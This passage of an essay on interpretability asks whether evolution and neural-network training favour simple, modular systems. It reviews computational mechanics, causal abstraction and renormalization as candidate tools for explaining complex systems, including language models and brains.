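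The proofs also apply only to particular kinds of explanation. Nanda and colleagues explained modular addition using waves spread across hundreds of neurons, rather than the smallest set of neurons that worked. A compact explanation may use variables that no search for subsets of neurons would find, so we can't infer from the difficulty of that search how hard the explanation is to find.

### Do evolution and training favour simple systems?

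If evolution and training usually produced modular or symmetrical systems, worst-case results would matter less. Simon argued that evolution should favour modules, using a story about two watchmakers. Each makes watches of 1,000 parts and has a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. Tempus has to start again after an interruption, so he finishes about one attempt in 23,000. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so an interruption loses him only the unit he is working on. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

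The watchmaker story explains why stable intermediate stages help, but nature need not work as a watchmaker does. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested when modules evolve, using simulated four-input circuits built from NAND gates. One goal was to output 1 if exactly one of the first two inputs was 1 and exactly one of the last two was 1. When this goal stayed fixed, the circuits that evolved worked but were not modular.

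Kashtan and Alon then switched every 20 generations between this goal and a similar one that replaced "and" with "or". The circuits evolved a separate module for each pair of inputs and another to combine the results, so each switch required only a small change. When the researchers held the goal fixed again, the modules tended to disappear. Modularity can therefore evolve if the environment keeps changing in ways that reuse the same subtasks, but evolution does not produce it automatically.

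Iain Johnston and colleagues argued in 2022 that evolution also has a bias towards simplicity that does not depend on selection. Mutations change the genetic instructions for building a structure, and random changes are much more likely to produce structures that need only short instructions. If one structure needs 20 fewer bits of instructions than another, it should arise roughly a million times as often. They found this pattern in protein complexes, RNA structures and a model of a gene network. Symmetrical protein complexes are much more common than they would be if all shapes were equally likely.

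Neural networks have a similar bias. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis gave random weights to small networks with seven on-off inputs. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ ways to assign an output of 0 or 1 to every combination. If all these assignments were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice, but the simple ones appeared again and again.

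This bias is about what a network computes, but interpretability researchers also need the mechanism to be simple. Thompson's evolved circuit had a trivial task, yet it used cells with no connected path to the output. Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks often failed to reuse a module even when a task required the same operation twice. Daniel Filan and colleagues, however, found in 2021 that the neurons in trained networks usually form clearer clusters than those in random networks. But a cluster of connections may not correspond to a meaningful subtask, as the worm's wiring and signalling show.

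Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the underlying assumption the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise well. They argue that reverse-engineering networks is hopeless without it. The evidence supports the weaker claim that some parts of an evolved or trained system are simple because simple solutions are easy to find, but other parts are not simple.

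### Candidates for a general toolkit

Computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, groups the histories found in a long record of a system's behaviour. Two histories belong to the same group if they imply the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. These groups are the smallest set of states that predicts as well as the full history, and the method also gives the probabilities of moving between them.

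Suppose a source never produces two 1s in a row and chooses the symbol after each 0 by tossing a coin. There are 144 possible histories of ten symbols, but only the last symbol matters for predicting the next, so computational mechanics reduces the histories to two states. The method works well when the number of states is small. Text has far too many possible histories for researchers to collect enough examples of each. The method can also miss a deterministic rule. Given a moderate amount of data from Rule 30's centre column, it would probably model the column as coin tosses.

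The most relevant success of computational mechanics with neural networks is also small. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from sources with only a few hidden states. The theory predicts how an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state should change with each symbol. The predicted pattern is a fractal, and they found it in the network's activations. Nobody has done the same for everything a full language model does.

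Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network is using a particular algorithm. They change the internal values of both and score how well the two match. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it adds the first two and then the third. We run it on 1, 2 and 3, then on 4, 5 and 6, and copy the activations that should contain 4 + 5 from the second run into the first. If we are right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12.

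This method has worked on much larger models. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights, on the task of deciding whether a price falls between two limits. The algorithm that best matched Alpaca's computation checks each limit separately and combines the results. This explanation covers only that narrow task.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that such a top-down search also can't discover a circuit for an algorithm that nobody has specified. Méloux and colleagues found that even when an algorithm matches the system well, other algorithms may match it too.

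Renormalization describes a system at a series of coarser scales by repeatedly grouping its parts according to a rule. In a magnet, the natural rule is to group neighbouring spins. Brains and neural networks often have no equally natural rule, because a neuron may work closely with others far away. In 2019 Leenoy Meshulam and colleagues instead grouped neurons by how strongly their activity was correlated, repeatedly combining the most correlated ones in recordings of more than 1,000 cells from the mouse hippocampus. Several properties of the combined activity changed in a regular way from one scale to the next, as they do in a magnet near its phase transition.

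This is one of the largest biological systems to which anyone has applied the method, but the result summarises the activity without explaining how the hippocampus works. Mia Morrell, Audrey Sederberg and Ilya Nemenman showed in 2021 that simulated neurons produce similar patterns without interacting if they respond to a few shared signals, so the pattern is not enough to identify the mechanism, as with the rhythms of the 6502.

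No toolkit can find the shortest explanation of every system, because such a toolkit could also compute the shortest description of any string, which is impossible. It could still test a new system for the properties that have made others tractable, by looking for interchangeable parts and symmetries, measuring how much pair interactions explain, estimating the treewidth, and searching for groups that affect one another only weakly. The 6502 would be a good test, because engineers could check whether the toolkit had found its adder and registers or only patterns that look meaningful.
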